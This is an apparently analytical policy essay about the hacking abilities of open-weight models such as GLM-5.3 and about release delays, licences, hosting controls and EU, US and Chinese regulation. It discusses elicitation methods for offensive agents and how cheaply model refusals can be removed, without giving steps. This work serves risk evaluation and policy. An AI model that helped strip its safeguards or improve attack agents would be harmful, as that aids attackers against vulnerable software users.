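An attacker with very little money can also improve an agent. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) set a budget of eight GPU-hours, which cost less than $36, and allowed no help from people or stronger models. Their agent ran Qwen2.5-Coder, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters, in an existing harness. It succeeded on 58% of single attempts at 36 test challenges from a competition for high school students.

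The researchers compared five kinds of improvement: more attempts, longer attempts, revised instructions, further training and a redesigned workflow. Letting the model revise its own instructions after each failure produced the best result within the budget, a success rate of over 81%, which was more than 40% above the starting score. Further training also helped, even with only 33 records of the agent's own successes.

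Part of the 40% comes from the way of counting. The starting score is for one attempt, while the improved score counts a challenge as solved if any of several attempts succeeds. For plain retries, the standard estimate of this chance is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where n is the number of recorded runs, c is how many succeeded, k is the number of attempts allowed and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. If an agent solves a challenge in 3 of 12 runs, it scores 25% with one attempt and 84% with five, though nothing about the agent has changed.

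Whether an evaluator should count this as a real gain depends on the target. Someone studying a program on their own computer can retry as often as they like, so the higher figure is the right one. A login page that locks the account after several failures limits retries, so the attacker has to improve the agent beforehand, which Wei and colleagues found takes more computing for the same benefit.

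The study tested a model from 2024 on high school puzzles, so its numbers can't show how much today's agents would gain. Its advice is more relevant today. Wei and colleagues recommend that evaluators keep increasing the number and length of attempts until the score stops rising, and show that it has stopped.

Z.ai's published results for GLM-5.3 don't meet that standard. The model card, *GLM-5.3*, reports that the model solved 105 tasks on the exploitation benchmark ExploitGym with a two-hour limit and 130 with a six-hour limit, while Kimi K3 solved 36 and 70. Z.ai adjusts these limits for each model's speed, so they aren't clock hours, as noze explains in *GLM-5.3*. Both models' scores were still rising at two hours, and the card doesn't show whether they had levelled off by six.

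The same card lists 16 benchmarks, three of them on hacking, but gives no results for a copy of the model with its refusals removed or with extra training in hacking. Z.ai may have run such tests privately.

### How Z.ai released GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and warned about its hacking ability. The company said it would spend about two weeks on security assessments and stronger safeguards before publishing the weights. Until then, only selected partners would be able to use the most sensitive functions. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, told Baptista and Chen that, as far as he knew, no Chinese developer had publicly justified a delay on safety grounds before.

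Z.ai also argued for openness in the announcement, saying that small security teams and open-source developers should have advanced defensive tools, not just the customers of a few closed providers. It started a programme called Open Source Shield to audit selected projects and give their developers access to its models. Axios reports that Z.ai also acknowledged that it couldn't control how people modified or used the model once the weights were public.

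Z.ai gave 28 August as the release date. noze, which looked at the Hugging Face repository on 2 September, dates the weights to 25 August. Both dates could be right if Z.ai uploaded the files a few days before making them public. By 2 September, Hugging Face showed 94,403 downloads of the full model.

While Z.ai delayed releasing the full model's weights, it released those of GLM-5.3-Flash, which is less than half the size, under the MIT licence. Anthropic's researchers later used Flash to build a reliable exploit for about $20. A developer that holds back its strongest model for safety reasons should also test whether the smaller one should be held back too.

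### What two weeks can buy

Two weeks is enough time to remove a model's refusals and test the result. Anthropic estimates that an experienced team needs about 600 GPU-hours to remove them, which is 75 hours on one server with eight GPUs. Z.ai or its partners could have made a copy without refusals in the first week and spent the second measuring what it could do.

A thorough outside assessment takes longer than two weeks. CAISI (2026) completed its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July, 22 days after the release, and published the findings on 17 July. A government institute needs access to the model before the announcement to influence a decision that the developer makes within two weeks.

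Two weeks helps people who run vulnerable software far less. Four days after the announcement, about 98% of the flaws in Z.ai's register were still under embargo. baeke.info (2026) reports that the flaws had gone unnoticed for 26.6 years on average. Code that old has often spread into many products, and the maker of each product has to ship its own fix.

Customers also have to install the fixes, most of which weren't ready. Even if every fix had been ready on 14 August, a company that updates its systems every 91 days would have had a 14/91, or about 15%, chance of updating in the two weeks before the weights came out. For a company that updates every 30 days, the chance would have been about 47%. Only companies that update at least every two weeks could have counted on being protected by then.

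A delay is useful mainly because the developer can still change its plans, for example by retraining the model or cancelling the release.

A calculation shows how much this depends on the test. Take the earlier example of a release with an 80% chance of doing good worth 1 unit a month and a 20% chance of doing harm worth 5 units a month, over 12 months. Publishing the weights at once has an expected value of −2.4. Now suppose the developer waits half a month for a test that catches a harmful model with probability d and never blocks a good one, and publishes only if the test finds nothing. The expected value is then

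0.8 × 11.5 − 0.2 × (1 − d) × 5 × 11.5 = 9.2 − 11.5 × (1 − d).

| Chance that the test catches a harmful model | Expected value of waiting, then deciding |
|---|---|
| 0% | −2.3 |
| 20% | 0 |
| 50% | 3.45 |
| 80% | 6.9 |

Waiting without a useful test improves the result by only 0.1. Almost all the benefit comes from finding bad models and blocking their release. Even a fairly weak test is worth having in this example, though false alarms would reduce its value. If the test wrongly blocked a quarter of good models, every figure in the table would fall by 2.3.

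A developer that would release the weights regardless of the test result is in the top row. Z.ai announced an approximate release date along with the delay, so it is hard to tell what result, if any, would have stopped the release. Its open-ended delay for GLM-5.4 is better because the company has not committed to a date. It would be more convincing if Z.ai also stated the result the model must reach before release.

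### What each option can enforce

Developers, governments and intermediary companies can take several measures, including delaying release. These measures differ mainly in whether they still work against someone who has the weights and ignores the rules.

| Option | What it can enforce | What it can't |
|---|---|---|
| Withholding the weights | Every safeguard on the developer's own service | Anything about other developers' models |
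| Staged access | Who uses the model before release | Who uses it afterwards |
| Licence terms | Conditions on companies that a court can reach | Conditions on criminals |
| Action by hosting and cloud companies | Removal of files and closure of accounts on their own systems | Limits on copies held elsewhere |
| Early access for defenders | A head start for those selected | Installation of the fixes they produce |
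| Faster patching | Protection from repaired flaws, whatever model the attacker has | Protection of devices that get no updates |

*Withholding the weights* is the only option that keeps all the developer's safeguards, but its effect on attackers depends on what else they can download. If Z.ai had kept GLM-5.3 private, an attacker in September would have had to use GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3, both much weaker at writing exploits. Withholding also deprives honest users of the assurance that nobody can cut off their access, which The Context's *GLM-5.2 Goes Fully Open* (2026) describes as Z.ai's selling point in June.

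Staged access ends with publication unless the developer permanently withholds something. De Gregorio suggests publishing a model's core weights while restricting components or fine-tuning abilities tied to offensive hacking, but says this is technically challenging. Developers would need a way to separate those abilities from ordinary programming, and the difficulty of doing so is also the main obstacle to making safeguards survive modification.

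*Licence terms* mostly affect companies with something to lose. The security review in the GLM-5.3 licence binds only very large cloud businesses, and Z.ai alone decides what the review covers. As noze points out, the clause leaves out companies that build the model into a product with specific features. It also doesn't apply to the smaller Flash model, so even the largest cloud company can sell access to Flash without a review.

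Hosting and cloud companies can do more to prevent misuse than licences can, because they control files and machines. Hugging Face could take down copies of a model that have had their refusals removed, which would stop casual users from finding them there, but it couldn't remove copies that people had saved or posted elsewhere. A company that rents out GPUs can check who its customers are and close an account after a complaint that its servers are being used in an attack. It doesn't normally read the output of customers' private models, and doing so would upset honest customers.

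American companies also don't control all the hardware. The GLM-5.3 documentation included instructions for Huawei's Ascend chips as soon as the weights came out. Attackers could therefore run the model elsewhere even if every American cloud company checked identities, though the checks could still inconvenience those who want a cheap server at short notice.

*Early access for defenders* doesn't require publishing the weights later. Through Open Source Shield, Z.ai can scan a project's code on its own computers and send the results to the project's maintainers. This gives many volunteer maintainers the benefit they most need without giving attackers a copy of the model. The approach suits public source code better than private logs or programs, which their owners may not want to send to an outside provider.

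Faster patching is the one measure that works equally well against open-weight, closed and stolen models, but it is also the slowest to put in place. The risk from releasing a model depends on how quickly people actually patch, so a developer can't justify releasing one now by expecting patching to get faster.

Early access and staged access have to come before publication, and both achieve more if the developer has not yet promised a release date. After the weights are published, the main remaining measures are patching and cooperation from hosting companies.

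### European law

Of the laws considered here, only the European Union's AI Act is already in force. It also covers foreign developers. De Gregorio notes that publishing a model on Hugging Face makes it available in the EU and so brings it under the Act.

The Act exempts developers of open-source models from some documentation duties, but not if the model has "systemic risk". Under Article 55, the developer of such a model must evaluate it (including by adversarial testing), assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect it against theft. Article 51 presumes that a model is capable enough to fall into this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The European Commission can also designate a model below that level.

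A threshold based on computation can be awkward to apply, as GLM-5.3 shows. By the rough calculation at the start, pretraining GLM-5 took about 7 × 10²⁴ operations. If GLM-5.3's base model took a similar amount, pretraining alone leaves it about 30% below the threshold. Whether it crosses depends on how much computation Z.ai used in post-training, which is unpublished. The Commission could settle the matter by designating the model. De Gregorio warned in 2025 that such thresholds can miss efficient but dangerous models, and recommended adjusting them based on evaluation results.

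A voluntary code of practice describes how developers can meet these duties. De Gregorio criticised a draft because securing unreleased weights and monitoring use do nothing about copies that are already public. Under the final code, published in July 2025, signatories should put as much effort into eliciting a model's abilities as relevant attackers would, including by fine-tuning it. For an open-weight model, this comes close to requiring a worst-case test. The Act still binds companies that haven't signed the code.

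The Act as adopted gave the Commission power to enforce these duties from 2 August 2026, a few weeks before Z.ai published the GLM-5.3 weights. The Commission can fine a developer or order it to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. These powers are most useful before publication, because someone using a model for crime has no reason to give up their copy in a recall.

The law also places few duties on people who modify a model. Commission guidelines from July 2025 treat someone as the provider of a modified model if the change takes more than a third of the original training computation. Removing GLM-5.3's refusals took about 1/2,200 of the estimated pretraining computation. Under this test, the person who uploads the modified model doesn't take on a developer's duties, though criminal law still applies to anyone who uses it in an attack.

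### Bills before the US Congress

As of early December 2026, the United States has no comparable federal law. The most detailed proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which three Republicans and three Democrats introduced in the House on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The bill's requirements vary with the developer's size and include risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, one of the sponsors.

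The July version could apply to foreign companies. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) defines a frontier developer as any entity operating in "interstate or foreign commerce" that has trained a frontier model or started to. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) likewise refers to models that developers make available, or people use, in such commerce. Z.ai sells subscriptions to American programmers, so it would probably meet the commerce part of the definition.

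GLM-5.3 almost certainly wouldn't meet the bill's other requirement, that training took more than 10²⁶ operations, including later substantial modifications. That threshold is about 14 times the estimate for GLM-5. A model with the same 40 billion active weights would need more than 400 trillion tokens of pretraining to reach it, and Z.ai used 28.5 trillion. The strongest open-weight model for hacking in CAISI's tests would therefore fall outside a bill about catastrophic risk, wherever its developer was based.

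An earlier draft from June was also limited to developers with more than $50 million in gross revenue, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Revenue is a reasonable guide to how much paperwork a company can handle, but a poor guide to the harm a model can do once anyone can download it, because a small company's weights spread as easily as a large one's.

The July bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or limit a frontier model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. According to PolicyRisk, a site that summarises legislation, provisional orders could lapse after about 45 days, and final orders would generally last up to 90 days and be renewable. Such an order could work well against an American company that runs its own model, but a company in Beijing might ignore it.

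Other proposals have the same difficulty. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes a bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports on a Senate draft that would also give AI companies a duty of care. Blocking a release could keep an American developer's weights private, but shutting down a model after release works only if whoever is running it obeys the order.

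Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act, so its definitions may change. *The strongest AI bills yet*, published by the news site Transformer on 4 December, describes two competing bills. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released, which is the right time to review an open-weight model if the developer is subject to US law. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, which seems hard to do at Chinese developers such as Z.ai or Moonshot.

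Congress is also considering a bill to influence which models people download by promoting American open models and publicising the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). Banks and hospitals might follow such advice, but an attacker looking for the best hacking model would have no reason to, and might even find the list of risks useful.

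### China's planned standards

China's government is in the best position to regulate the strongest open-weight models before release, because their developers, Moonshot and Z.ai, are based in Beijing. On 3 November 2026, the country's economic planning agency said it would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to the Chinese news site ifeng.

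A standard for the whole life cycle could cover the decision to publish weights. The announcement leaves open how strict the standard would be and whether it would treat open-weight models differently from models offered as services. Chinese developers have won many foreign users by publishing their models, so a rule that stopped or delayed releases would cost companies business when the government wants them to succeed. Requiring a test before publication would cost them much less.

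If a release standard only sets a minimum refusal rate for the model as shipped, a company could pass with refusals that attackers would soon remove. Regulators would have a much better idea of what they were allowing if the standard required testing the model with its refusals removed, in a good harness and after further training in hacking.
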